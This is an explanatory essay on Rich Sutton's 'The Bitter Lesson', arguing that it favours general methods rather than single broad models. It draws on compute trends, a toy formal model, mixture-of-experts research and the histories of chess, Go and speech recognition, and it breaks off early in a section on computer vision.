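# Does the bitter lesson favour general methods or general models?

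## What Sutton's essay claims

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that use growing amounts of computation will, in the long run, far outperform methods that artificial intelligence (AI) researchers build from their own knowledge of a subject. Sutton, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard machine learning textbook, published the essay on his website in March 2019. It is just over a thousand words long.

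People now cite the essay on whether one broad AI model will replace many single-purpose systems, a question Sutton did not take up there. The shared word "general" makes the essay seem relevant, but a general method is a procedure that works in many domains with little change, while a general model is one trained program that performs many different tasks. Someone could believe in general methods and still doubt that one general model will replace specialised systems.

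### Cheap computation

Sutton attributes this to the falling cost of computation. He generalises Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to a steady exponential fall in the cost of a unit of computation. He thinks most AI researchers work as if the computation available to them were fixed, in which case about the only way to improve a program is to add more human knowledge. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it gain the advantage.

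Recent data support the trend. The research group Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%. At 49% a year, it doubles every 1.7 years, and computation becomes about 3.3 times cheaper over a three-year project and about 54 times cheaper over a ten-year one. Epoch AI had earlier estimated slower growth, with performance per dollar doubling every 2.07 years for the graphics processors that machine-learning researchers typically use and every 2.95 years for the top processors of the day.

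Most of the recent growth in compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model) came from bigger budgets rather than falling cost. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose roughly sixteenfold, from under $4 billion at the start of 2023 to about $60 billion at the end of 2025, while performance per dollar rose about 2.5 times. Sutton's argument holds in either case, because it requires only that compute keep growing. Unlike improvements in chip design, though, increases in spending can be reversed.

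### The four steps

Sutton draws a four-step pattern from the history of the field. For example, suppose a team wants a program that reads handwritten digits.

1. The team builds its knowledge in. It writes rules: a seven has a flat stroke on top, an eight has two closed loops.
2. The rules help at once. Sutton adds that this is personally satisfying to the researcher, which is part of why the habit persists.
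3. Progress levels off. Some people cross their sevens and some leave their eights open, every new rule interferes with the old ones, and a faster computer only runs the same rules faster.
4. A rival team drops the rules, gives a learning program a very large number of labelled digits and a great deal of compute, and overtakes the first.

The third step is the most important to the argument, because Sutton claims there that built-in knowledge can hold back later progress as well as stop producing gains. He gives three reasons. Researchers who spend time encoding knowledge have less time to work on using computation. They also become psychologically committed to the approach they have invested in. Finally, human knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make general methods harder to apply. Sutton grants that the two approaches need not conflict, but says they tend to in practice.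 The lesson is "bitter" because researchers preferred the approach that lost.

Sutton's evidence comes from computer chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, so the lesson generalises from history and has no formal proof. It also gives no timescale. Sutton writes "ultimately" and "in the long run", and says the pattern in Go came twenty years after the one in chess. A hand-built system that leads its field today is therefore no counterexample, since it may be at step two, where built-in knowledge still helps. This makes the claim hard to refute in any particular year, and anyone who uses it to forecast has to get the dates from somewhere else.

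### Search and learning

Sutton names search and learning as two methods that seem to scale without limit as compute grows. A game as simple as noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) can illustrate both.

A program that searches tries each legal move, then each possible reply, and so on to the end of the game, and picks a move after which the opponent cannot force a win. A tic-tac-toe board can be filled in at most 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders, so an ordinary computer can check them all. Chess is far too big for that, but the same procedure still works if it stops early and estimates how good each position is. With about 30 legal moves per position, looking four moves ahead (counting both players' moves) means checking 30⁴ = 810,000 lines of play, and looking six ahead means checking 729 million. Those two extra moves take 900 times as much compute, but anyone with that compute can look further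 ahead without learning anything new about chess.

A program that learns can start with a table that holds one number for every position, its estimate of the chance of winning from there. Won positions get 1, lost or drawn ones get 0, and all the others start at 0.5. The program then plays many games, mostly choosing the move that leads to the highest number, and after such a move it corrects the earlier estimate in the light of the later one:

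$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,[V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)]$$

Here $V(S_t)$ is the estimate for the position before the move, $V(S_{t+1})$ is the estimate for the position after it, and $\alpha$ is a small number that sets the size of the correction. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, a position at 0.5 that leads straight to a win goes up to 0.55, and then to 0.595 the next time. Over thousands of games, the final wins and losses come to affect the estimates for even the opening moves. More compute allows more games, which improves the estimates.

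"Take the centre square if it is free" is good advice, but a hand-written rule like this works no better on a machine a thousand times faster. Sutton's case rests on the difference between such rules and methods that improve with more computation.

The learning program above is a small example of reinforcement learning, in which a program finds out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. If the program plays both sides, which researchers call self-play, compute is the only limit on the number of practice games. The table does not work for larger problems. Backgammon, for example, has about 10²⁰ positions, and no program will ever visit more than a tiny fraction of them.

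Modern systems replace the table with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, gives the standard terms. The strengths of the connections are the model's weights. Training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, over a great many examples. The result is a trained model, which for most purposes is the same thing as its weights.

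Developers train a large language model to predict text on a very broad collection of writing. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of data or tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a general-purpose model fine-tuned on radiological images. Developers also use reinforcement learning at this later stage, with rewards from people's judgements or, in mathematics and programming, from checks that an answer is correct.

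Compute can therefore be used both while a model trains and each time it runs. In noughts and crosses, the learner uses its compute before the game and the searcher uses it during the game. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from the later stages of training and from extra computation when a model is used, which lets it work through intermediate steps before it answers. Earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more data.

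### What "general" means in the essay

Towards the end of the essay Sutton praises "general purpose methods", by which he means methods that continue to improve with more computation even when the amount becomes very great. His two examples, search and learning, are both procedures. The update rule above is general in this sense. The same formula works for noughts and crosses, backgammon and many problems that are not games, but the table of numbers it produces for noughts and crosses is useless for anything else. Here a general method has produced a very narrow model, and nothing in the essay implies that this is a fault in the method.

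Sutton uses the phrase "meta-methods" a few lines later, after arguing that the contents of minds, such as ideas about space, objects, other agents or symmetry, are endlessly complex because the outside world is. He says researchers should stop building in these contents and build in only the meta-methods "that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity". The prefix "meta" indicates that people supply a procedure for acquiring knowledge rather than the knowledge itself.

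He then says that he wants agents that can "discover like we can", rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered. This passage is the best evidence in the essay for a broad model. People make discoveries in every field they turn to, and a mind that has to cope with space, objects and other agents sounds broader than a chess program. Sutton's own ambitions do seem broad. But his contrast is about where an agent's knowledge comes from, and it leaves open how much of that knowledge has to sit in one set of weights. A thousand agents that each applied the same learning procedure to a different domain would fit his description, and so would a single agent that learned all thousand domains.

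The wording of the rest of the essay supports the same reading. The word "task" never occurs, and "models" occurs once, in "hidden Markov models", a statistical technique from speech recognition. Sutton also reports the defeated chess researchers' complaint that brute-force search "was not a general strategy". The program they were complaining about ran on special hardware and played only chess, but Sutton still counts it as evidence for general methods. He could hardly do so if "general" meant that one system performs many tasks.

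Sutton has kept to this usage. In a 2026 lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported in the student newspaper The Tech (2026), he described his goal as an agent's mind that is "general, domain-independent, contains nothing specific to the world". This describes the mind before it has learned anything. The agent is meant to learn a great deal that is specific to whatever part of the world it spends time in.

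Readers disagree about how strong the lesson is. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes a "hard" reading, that scale is all you need, from a "soft" one, that approaches that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to those that rely on computation. The soft reading fits the essay better because Sutton bases the lesson on historical observations, though he also gives the hard one some support by writing that using computation is "the only thing that matters in the long run". The two readings differ on how much human knowledge a successful system can do without, and neither settles how many tasks one trained system should cover.

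### Two rival predictions

Because the essay is silent on that point, people who accept it have gone on to predict opposite things.

The first prediction is that one broad model will come to handle the narrow tasks. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, introduced Gato, a single neural network from the AI company DeepMind that plays Atari games, captions images, chats and stacks blocks with a robot arm, all with the same weights. They cite Sutton for the statement that "generic models that are better at leveraging computation" have tended to eventually overtake more specialised approaches. Sutton wrote "methods", and changing the word to "models" turns a claim about procedures into a claim about what the procedures produce. Reed and colleagues also offer a hypothesis to test, which is that with more data, more compute, larger models and a wider range of training tasks,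 such an agent could move towards covering any task of interest. If they are right, narrow models are temporary, much as hand-written rules are for Sutton.

The second prediction is that narrow systems will remain, but developers will train them instead of engineering them. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, explicitly agree with the bitter lesson in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They distinguish domain knowledge, which people build into a system, from specialisation, which means directing a system's data, training and compute at one subject. They argue that domain knowledge becomes less useful as compute grows, but specialisation does not. Their example is protein folding, which involves predicting the shape a protein folds into. Developers will need to know less and less about proteins to build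 a system that solves this problem, but the system will still do better if it concentrates on proteins.

"Narrow" is a matter of degree, and sources differ on where to draw the line. Goldfeder and colleagues treat AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure program, as the archetype of a specialised system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists its successor, AlphaFold 3, under general-purpose AI, on the grounds that a model that predicts structures for diverse classes of molecules can be adapted to a variety of tasks. The two predictions still differ clearly at the extremes, where one implies a single model for proteins, chess, weather and conversation, and the other implies a separate model for each.

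Both sides expect hand-built knowledge to fall behind learned systems, so a learned system that beats a hand-engineered one supports both and doesn't help decide between them. They expect different results only when a broad model is compared with a narrow model that also learned its skill and used comparable compute.

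## Methods, trained models and deployed systems

People call training procedures, trained models and commercial products "general". Any one of these can be broad while the others are narrow, so anyone comparing a broad model with a narrow one first has to check that both are models.

### Three kinds of breadth

The breadth of a method is the number of domains in which people can use it with little change. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by self-play, used a fairly broad method. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues used the same algorithm, network design and settings for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), except that they scaled the amount of random exploration to the typical number of legal moves in each game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes, however, that people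 designed the network's input and output layers by hand for each game.

A model's breadth is the number of tasks that one set of weights performs. Each AlphaZero model is narrow by this measure. Silver and colleagues trained "a separate instance" for each game, from random starting weights, so the name "AlphaZero" refers to one method and three models. According to *Learning to Play*, a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

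Counting tasks is a little arbitrary. The European Union's AI Act, as reproduced on the website *AI Act Documents*, describes general-purpose models by their ability to "competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks", a phrase that does not specify what makes two tasks distinct. Someone who counted chess openings and chess endgames separately could call a chess network broad. A useful comparison therefore needs a list of tasks agreed before anyone looks at the scores.

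The breadth of a deployed system is the range of things its users can do with it, which depends on tools, instructions, safeguards and access limits as well as the model's weights. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, and found no clear, consistent definition of "AI model" or "AI system". They propose that a model consists of trained parameters (the weights) and an architecture, while a system consists of a model plus further components, including an interface. The AI Act makes a similar distinction. This distinction can matter in court. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case over obscene material from the chat application AlienChat, in which the court blamed the application's developers rather than the underlying model, because components they had added caused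 the behaviour.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026, are two deployed systems that share one model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as "the same underlying model". Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. The *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) for the previous version, 5.1, calls Fable and Mythos "two configurations" of one large language model.

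When Fable's safeguards flag a request, a different model usually answers it. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications send flagged cybersecurity queries to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology queries to Claude Opus 5, both less capable models. Someone who asks Fable about tax law and then about a software vulnerability may therefore get answers from two sets of weights. The new model's two configurations, Fable and Mythos, score almost the same on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks (74.6% and 75.3%). But Anthropic reports only the Mythos score for two cybersecurity tests and one protein design test, fields in which most users can't get the model's full capability.

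A system can also do more than its model can alone. Fable used tools to score 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects. A chatbot that passed every chess position to a chess engine would play superb chess, but that would not show that its own weights had learned the game. Similarly, a single product that does everything could have dozens of narrow models behind it, so its breadth would not confirm the prediction that one model will replace narrow ones.

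### Domain knowledge and specialisation

Goldfeder and colleagues rely on the difference between domain knowledge and specialisation, which is easy to miss because the old hand-built systems had both. The difference is visible in cases where one changes while the other stays fixed.

The chess program Stockfish, in the 2016 version that AlphaZero beat, contained a great deal of domain knowledge. According to Silver and colleagues, it scored positions using handcrafted features, including the value of each piece, pawn structure, king safety and a bonus for having both bishops. AlphaZero's chess network started with only the rules. Stockfish and AlphaZero's chess network were both completely specialised, since they played only chess.

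DeepMind developed AlphaZero from AlphaGo Zero, its earlier Go program. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change what the position means, so AlphaGo Zero's developers could turn each training position into eight. Chess has no such symmetry, because pawns only move forward, so Silver and colleagues left this trick out of AlphaZero, even for Go. Their Go network had less domain knowledge built in than AlphaGo Zero but was just as specialised, and it won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. The match can't show that dropping the trick helped, because the two programs also differed in other ways.

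A team could also hold domain knowledge fixed and vary specialisation. It could take one learning program with no built-in knowledge of biology, then train one copy on proteins alone and another on proteins, chess and weather. If the first copy predicted protein structures better, the advantage would come from specialisation rather than domain knowledge. Goldfeder and colleagues expect this result.

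Sutton's reasons for thinking that built-in knowledge holds back progress mostly don't apply to specialisation. Restricting the training data to one subject, such as proteins, takes little time and leaves the learning procedure unchanged, so the procedure is no harder to scale. His point about psychological commitment might still apply, since a team can become attached to a specialised product as easily as to a set of rules.

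Specialisation also has a weakness, because a domain may run out of data. Self-play produces as many games of chess as anyone can pay for, but people have to establish protein structures by experiment, so at some point more compute on the same protein data may gain very little. Whether data from other subjects would then help depends on transfer (improvement on one task from training on others), and we can't settle that by distinguishing knowledge from specialisation.

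### A two-by-two grid

Most AI systems can be classified by whether people wrote in their knowledge of the task or the systems learned it, and by whether they perform a great many tasks or only one task or a small family of tasks.

| | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| **Hand-built** | Deep Blue | Cyc |
| **Learned** | AlphaZero (each trained network) | A large language model |

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated positions using features that human experts had designed. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 to write down common sense by hand, as a huge collection of facts and rules that a program could use to reason about almost any subject.

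The rows record only where a system's knowledge of its task came from, so they don't exactly match the winners and losers in Sutton's history. Sutton counts Deep Blue's victory as a success for search, a general method, but the system is in the top row because it also relied on hand-built evaluation of positions. Sutton notes that learning played little part in it.

Sutton's lesson is mainly about moving down the grid. Chess programs moved down when AlphaZero's learned network replaced handcrafted features, but they stayed in the narrow column. If a large language model answers everyday questions better than Cyc, that is also a move down, in the broad column. The broad-model claim, that one model will match the specialists at their own tasks, is about moving from left to right along the bottom row. Comparing Deep Blue with a large language model would be a diagonal move, so the result would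 not show whether learning or breadth was responsible for the difference.

### AlphaFold 2 and mixture-of-experts models

AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version of AlphaFold, doesn't fit neatly into any one row. It learned its weights from data, but people built what they knew about molecular geometry into its architecture. The network treats the units of a protein chain as rigid pieces in three-dimensional space, and its predictions don't depend on which way the whole molecule faces.

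Almost every learned system has some structure of this kind. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks use convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector across an image, and "certain kinds of invariances". AlphaZero's networks also use convolution, which Silver and colleagues say suits Go better than chess. The vertical axis is therefore a scale. AlphaFold 2 belongs in the learned half because most of its information about how particular proteins fold came from training, but it is closer to the middle than AlphaZero.

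Goldfeder and colleagues attribute AlphaFold 2's success to "task-specific training and architectural choices". Training on one task is specialisation, but an architecture designed around proteins uses domain knowledge, which they expect to matter less and less. AlphaFold 2's success alone can't show how much each contributed, which weakens it as evidence for specialisation.

Mixture-of-experts models are hard to place on the other axis. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that these models only seem general and "achieve their best performance through internal specialization". If one expert handled biology and another law, we could fairly call the whole a bundle of narrow models.

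Researchers disagree about what the experts do. According to *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), some find that experts specialise in broad subjects such as coding or biology, and others find that they mostly handle surface features of syntax. *RouterInterp* (2026) argues that if experts specialised by subject, a few of them would receive many times their share of the text on a given subject, and most would receive almost none. It reports that Jiang and colleagues looked for this pattern in Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts language model, in 2024. They found little systematic variation between types of text, and concluded that routing followed syntax more than topic.

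More recent work finds specialisation at a finer grain. *The Expert Strikes Back* finds that early experts mostly handle word forms, middle ones syntax, deeper ones knowledge of particular domains and the last ones formatting. One expert in the language model OLMoE handles patent and legal citations. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) examines single neurons (the network's processing units) within experts. It finds that a single expert often serves several domains, while neurons within it favour particular ones. In OLMoE, the sets of neurons selected for different domains overlapped by about 24%. The overlap rose to 48% when only tokens that occur in every domain were compared, so differences in vocabulary explain part of the separation, but the model still uses different neurons for the same token in different kinds of text.

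Goldfeder and colleagues are right that these models specialise internally, but the parts are not narrow models. An expert belongs to one layer of the network and depends on all the other layers, so nobody could cut out the patent expert and use it as a patent program. Developers also train the experts and the router together. It therefore makes more sense to count the whole network as one broad model. Fable's arrangement is different because it passes flagged queries to another model.

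The choice affects what would count as a refutation. Goldfeder and colleagues say a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry won't match a protein specialist unless it specialises internally, for example by routing. With that exception, they could attribute almost any success of a broad model to hidden specialisation. If each set of weights counts as one model, the prediction can be tested by checking whether a single model matches the specialist.

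### The gap between the two claims

Neither Sutton nor Goldfeder and colleagues state their claims formally. The reconstruction below makes the bitter lesson stronger than it is in Sutton's essay, since Sutton draws on a handful of fields and doesn't claim that it holds for every task. The reconstruction covers only learning, not search.

Take a fixed list of tasks, each with a score. For a task $t$ and an amount of compute $c$, let $H_t(c)$ be the score of the best hand-built system that can run on that compute. Let $N_t(c)$ be the score of a narrow model, which a general method produces by training on $t$ alone. The bitter lesson is then that for every task $t$ there is some compute level $C_t$ such that

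$$N_t(c) > H_t(c) \quad \text{for all } c > C_t.$$

The level $C_t$ can differ from task to task, and nobody need know it in advance.

Now let $B_t(c)$ be the score on task $t$ of one broad model, which trains on the whole list with total compute $c$. The broad-model claim is that there is some compute level $C^*$ such that

$$B_t(c) \geq N_t(c) \quad \text{for every task } t \text{ and all } c > C^*.$$

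The bitter lesson compares $N$ with $H$ and doesn't involve $B$, so it puts no limit on how far a broad model might fall short of a narrow one.

As an invented example, suppose a learning method scores $100x/(x+1)$ out of 100 on a task when given $x$ units of compute. Hand-built systems score 80 at chess, 50 at protein structure and 75 at translation, and do not improve with more compute. A narrow model trained for each task overtakes the hand-built system once it has more than 4 units of compute for chess, 1 for protein structure and 3 for translation, so the bitter lesson holds for all three tasks.

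Next, one broad model trains on all three tasks with 27 units in total. It divides them equally, and practice on one task neither helps nor harms the others. It has 9 units for each task, against 27 for each narrow model:

| Task | Hand-built system | Narrow model (27 units) | Broad model (27 units in total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 80 | 96 | 90 |
| Protein structure | 50 | 96 | 90 |
| Translation | 75 | 96 | 90 |

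The broad model scores higher than every hand-built system but lower than every narrow model. More compute narrows the gap with the narrow models but doesn't close it, because the broad model always has a third as much compute for each task. At 270 units, the narrow models score 99.6 and the broad model scores 98.9. The bitter lesson is therefore true in this example even though the broad-model claim is false.

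This comparison is arguably unfair, because the three narrow models used 81 units between them. If the broad model also gets 81 units, it has 27 for each task and matches them on every task. The result therefore depends on whether "comparable compute" means the same amount for each model or the same amount for the whole set of tasks. Someone who wants the best possible chess program will care about compute per model, and a company that has to provide all three services will probably care about the total.

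Transfer matters as well. Suppose that each unit the broad model spends on one task is worth $s$ units to each of the other two. With total compute $c$, it then has the equivalent of

$$\frac{c}{3}(1 + 2s)$$

units for each task. With 27 units in total, it matches the narrow models only if $s$ is at least 1, which means that practice at translation helps its chess as much as practice at chess does. With 81 units, any positive transfer puts it ahead. But if $s$ is −0.25, so that the tasks interfere with one another, it scores only 93 even with 81 units, and the broad-model claim fails on the more generous budget too. The bitter lesson implies nothing about the value of $s$, which people have to measure.

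The implication fails in the other direction too. If $s$ were 1 and a hand-built chess program scored a perfect 100, the broad model would match every narrow model, but the bitter lesson would be false for chess.

The table is consistent with a weaker version of the broad-model claim, that broad models could displace narrow ones without ever matching them. Many users would be happy with 90 points and would rather maintain one model than three. This would depend on prices and on how much the last few points are worth, which may be a lot for a chess engine or a medical test.

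In practice the broad model sometimes wins by a wide margin. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compares Intern-S1-Pro, a very large model for scientific work in many fields, with Biology-Instruction, a model specialised in biology. Both trained on the same underlying biological data, though Intern-S1-Pro's developers had rewritten it in more fluent prose. Intern-S1-Pro scored 78.14 against 2.57 on a test about protein fluorescence, and 72.70 against 19.79 on one about enzyme functions. The paper credits the model's larger size and stronger general reasoning. Because the two models differ in size and in the wording of their data as well as in breadth, the result doesn't give a value for $s$. Measuring $s$ would take two models of the same size, trained on the same biology data in the same words and with the same compute spent on it, only one of which had also trained on anything else.

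## What won in chess, Go, speech and vision

As Sutton says, the winning systems in chess, Go, speech and vision all relied on search, learning or both. They also contained more human knowledge than his short accounts suggest, and each performed a single task.

### Deep Blue

Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997 by 3½ points to 2½. The machine linked 30 computers, each with 16 custom chess chips. Hsu (1999), who designed the chips, says in *IBM's Deep Blue chess grandmaster chips* that these 480 chips provided most of the machine's computing power. The physicist Michael Nielsen puts Deep Blue's peak speed at roughly 200 million positions a second in his notes on Sutton's essay. At that rate it could examine 36 billion positions in three minutes, about the average time for a move.

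The search used a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose the program has found one move that keeps the game level, then tries another and finds a reply that lets the opponent win a rook for nothing. It can reject the second move without checking any other replies, because that one reply already makes it worse than the first. If the program looks at the best moves first, pruning lets it search about twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation.

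The machine used chess knowledge to judge which side stood better at the end of each line of play. Its designers wanted the chip to include every evaluation term they could find in chess books, plus others to cover known weaknesses of computer players. Three of them, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, report in their 2002 paper *Deep Blue* that the machine used about 8,000 features and that the team set most of their values by hand. Nielsen quotes the example of a rook behind a pawn. The pawn normally blocks the rook's column, but if the pawn can capture an enemy pawn, the column may soon open, so the machine gave the rook about half the value of an open column. The team considered this feature critical in the second game of the match.

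Nielsen rightly concludes that Deep Blue was a hybrid of massive search and expert knowledge. Sutton calls it "simpler", which is fair only in comparison with the programs he has in mind, whose developers tried to make them consider a few sensible moves as a human master does. We can't tell from the rematch how much search and knowledge each contributed, because the team had increased both the number of chips and the number of features since Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996 with 216 chips and about 6,400 features.

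### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Go has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, and nobody managed to write a good evaluation function for it by hand. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, learned one instead. DeepMind first trained a neural network to predict the moves in about 30 million positions from strong human players' games, then improved it through self-play. DeepMind also supplied hand-designed inputs, such as how many empty points surrounded each group of stones.

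AlphaGo Zero (2017) used neither the human games nor most of those inputs. It received the positions of the stones, the recent moves and the rules. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. It played on 4 of Google's machine-learning chips (tensor processing units, or TPUs), while the older program had used 48.

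DeepMind also came close to testing Sutton's pattern directly when it trained the same network design on human games alone. This version was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human professionals' moves, but the self-taught version overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. Human knowledge helped early and then became a limit, although here it came from training data rather than rules.

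AlphaZero applied a slightly simplified version of the method to chess, shogi and Go. It works as follows.

1. A neural network looks at a position $s$ and gives each legal move $a$ a probability $P(s,a)$. It also gives the position a value $v$, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.
2. The program explores possible continuations. At each position it follows the move with the highest score,

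$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the average value found so far after that move, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ sets how much the program explores.

3. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages for all the moves that led there.
4. After 800 of these trials the program plays a real move, usually one that it tried often.
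5. When the game ends, the program stores three things for each position: the position itself, the share of trials $\pi(a)$ that each move received, and the final result $z$. Training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce

$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log P(s,a),$$

plus a small penalty on large weights.

To illustrate the second step with invented numbers, let $c$ be 1. The search has tried move A eight times, with an average value of 0.1, and move B once, with a value of 0.2. The network gave A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.3. A's score is 0.1 + 0.6 × 3/9 = 0.3, and B's is 0.2 + 0.3 × 3/2 = 0.65, so the search tries B next. B scores higher despite its lower probability because it has been tried less often and has a higher average value.

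The search usually chooses better moves than the network would alone, so the network is trained to predict the search's results. The next search then starts from better guesses. This process uses both of Sutton's methods, search and learning.

DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the games and 64 newer ones to train the networks. Training took 9 hours for chess, 12 for shogi and 34 for Go. In 100 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72. Against Elmo, a leading shogi program, it won 90, drew 2 and lost 8. Chess programmers objected that the conditions handicapped Stockfish, which had little memory and a fixed time of one minute per move. DeepMind played 1,000 more games under conditions closer to those of a tournament, and AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

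AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million. It won with far less search because it had used a great deal of compute to learn beforehand. Nielsen guesses, admitting he has no evidence, that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. A rough calculation supports him. At top speed, the 5,000 TPUs used to train AlphaZero perform about 1.5 × 10²² operations in nine hours. Deep Blue's general-purpose processors managed about 11 billion a second on a standard test, so they would have needed about 40,000 years to do the same work. Even if the TPUs ran at only 1% of their top speed, the figure would still be about 400 years. Hand-written evaluation was therefore the better choice in 1997, as one would expect from Sutton's pattern.

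MuZero (2019) removed one more piece of built-in knowledge. AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the position after each imagined move. MuZero instead learns a model that predicts rewards, values and good moves, and uses that model to search. It received only the legal moves in the actual position and the results of real play, though Nielsen writes that both programs started with the rules. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari video games. It still scored zero at Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare.

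Each new program used a broader method, but the trained models stayed narrow. Like AlphaZero, MuZero needed a separate network for each game, so its Pac-Man network was never trained on chess.

### Stockfish's learned evaluation

In 2020, Stockfish's developers responded to the learned programs by adding a small neural network that judges positions, while keeping their hand-built search. The idea came from computer shogi, where Yu Nasu had introduced it in 2018.

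The network had to be fast, because Stockfish's search needs millions of evaluations a second on an ordinary processor. Its inputs record where each piece stands in relation to a king, and each input adds its own list of numbers to a running total in the first layer. When a knight moves, the program subtracts the list for the old square and adds the list for the new one instead of recalculating the whole layer. The later layers are tiny, so they are quick to calculate.

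The first networks were trained on positions that Stockfish had searched and scored with its handwritten evaluation, so the old chess knowledge helped train the networks that replaced it. According to the developers, the new version, Stockfish 12, won ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against the previous version. The developers kept the handwritten evaluation for lopsided positions for some years, then removed it entirely in 2024.

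This repeats Sutton's pattern, but only in the evaluation. The search still contains many chess-specific rules that people wrote, including rules about which moves to skip. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source and fully learned player built on AlphaZero's method, overtook the hand-built Stockfish and won the main computer chess championship in 2019. Stockfish became a hybrid when it added its network. It then beat Leela in the final in late 2020 and kept winning.

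The developers use a large amount of compute to choose rules, which weakens this as a counterexample. People come up with the changes, and volunteers lend their computers to play thousands of test games for each one. The developers keep a change only if the program wins more with it.

### Speech recognition

Sutton's account of speech is the least accurate of the four. He describes a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which statistical methods based on hidden Markov models beat methods based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

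A hidden Markov model treats speech as a chain of hidden states, roughly one for each sound or part of a sound. For "yes", the chain goes through the sounds of *y*, *e* and *s*. At each moment, typically a hundredth of a second, the model either stays in its current state or moves on, and each state makes some acoustic signals more likely than others. Slow and fast pronunciations can both fit, because the model may stay in a state for as long as necessary. A recogniser then looks for the words $W$ that best explain the audio $A$:

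$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_W P(A \mid W)\,P(W).$$

The first factor measures how well the words fit the sound, and the second measures how likely people are to say them. The system estimates both factors from recordings and text, so more data and compute improve it.

The DARPA programme ran from 1971 to 1976 and aimed to build a system that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. According to Dennis Klatt's 1977 review, the system that met the goals was Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy, which understood about 95% of the test sentences. A system from the company BBN understood 44%, but its task was harder because its grammar allowed about six times as many possible words at each point.

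People wrote Harpy's grammar and pronunciations, and a program compiled them into a network of about 15,000 states. Harpy searched this network, keeping only the most promising paths at each step. Its developer, Bruce Lowerre, took the idea of one large network of states from Dragon, an earlier Carnegie Mellon system that used a hidden Markov model. He left out the probabilities of moving between states, so Harpy was not a hidden Markov model in the full sense.

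The winner of the 1970s speech recognition competition combined hand-written knowledge with efficient search, much as Deep Blue did. Statistical methods won later. A group at IBM under Frederick Jelinek developed hidden Markov models through the 1970s and 1980s, and these models dominated speech recognition by the late 1980s. Sutton is right that the field moved towards statistical methods, but he describes a change that took nearly two decades as the result of one contest.

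The later systems also used some human knowledge. People chose the list of basic speech sounds, wrote pronunciation dictionaries and processed the audio in ways modelled on human hearing. Around 2010, neural networks took over matching sounds to states, and later networks learned to convert audio directly to text. For most of this history, each trained recogniser handled one language. OpenAI's Whisper, which transcribes nearly a hundred languages with one set of weights, was released in 2022, decades after learned methods had won.

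### Computer vision

Before 2012, most image-recognition systems began with features that people had designed. SIFT, a well-known example, finds distinctive points in an image. It divides the area around each point into a 4 × 4 grid and records how strongly the brightness changes in eight directions within each cell, which gives 128 numbers per point. A learning program then used these numbers to decide what the image showed, so even these systems learned their final step.

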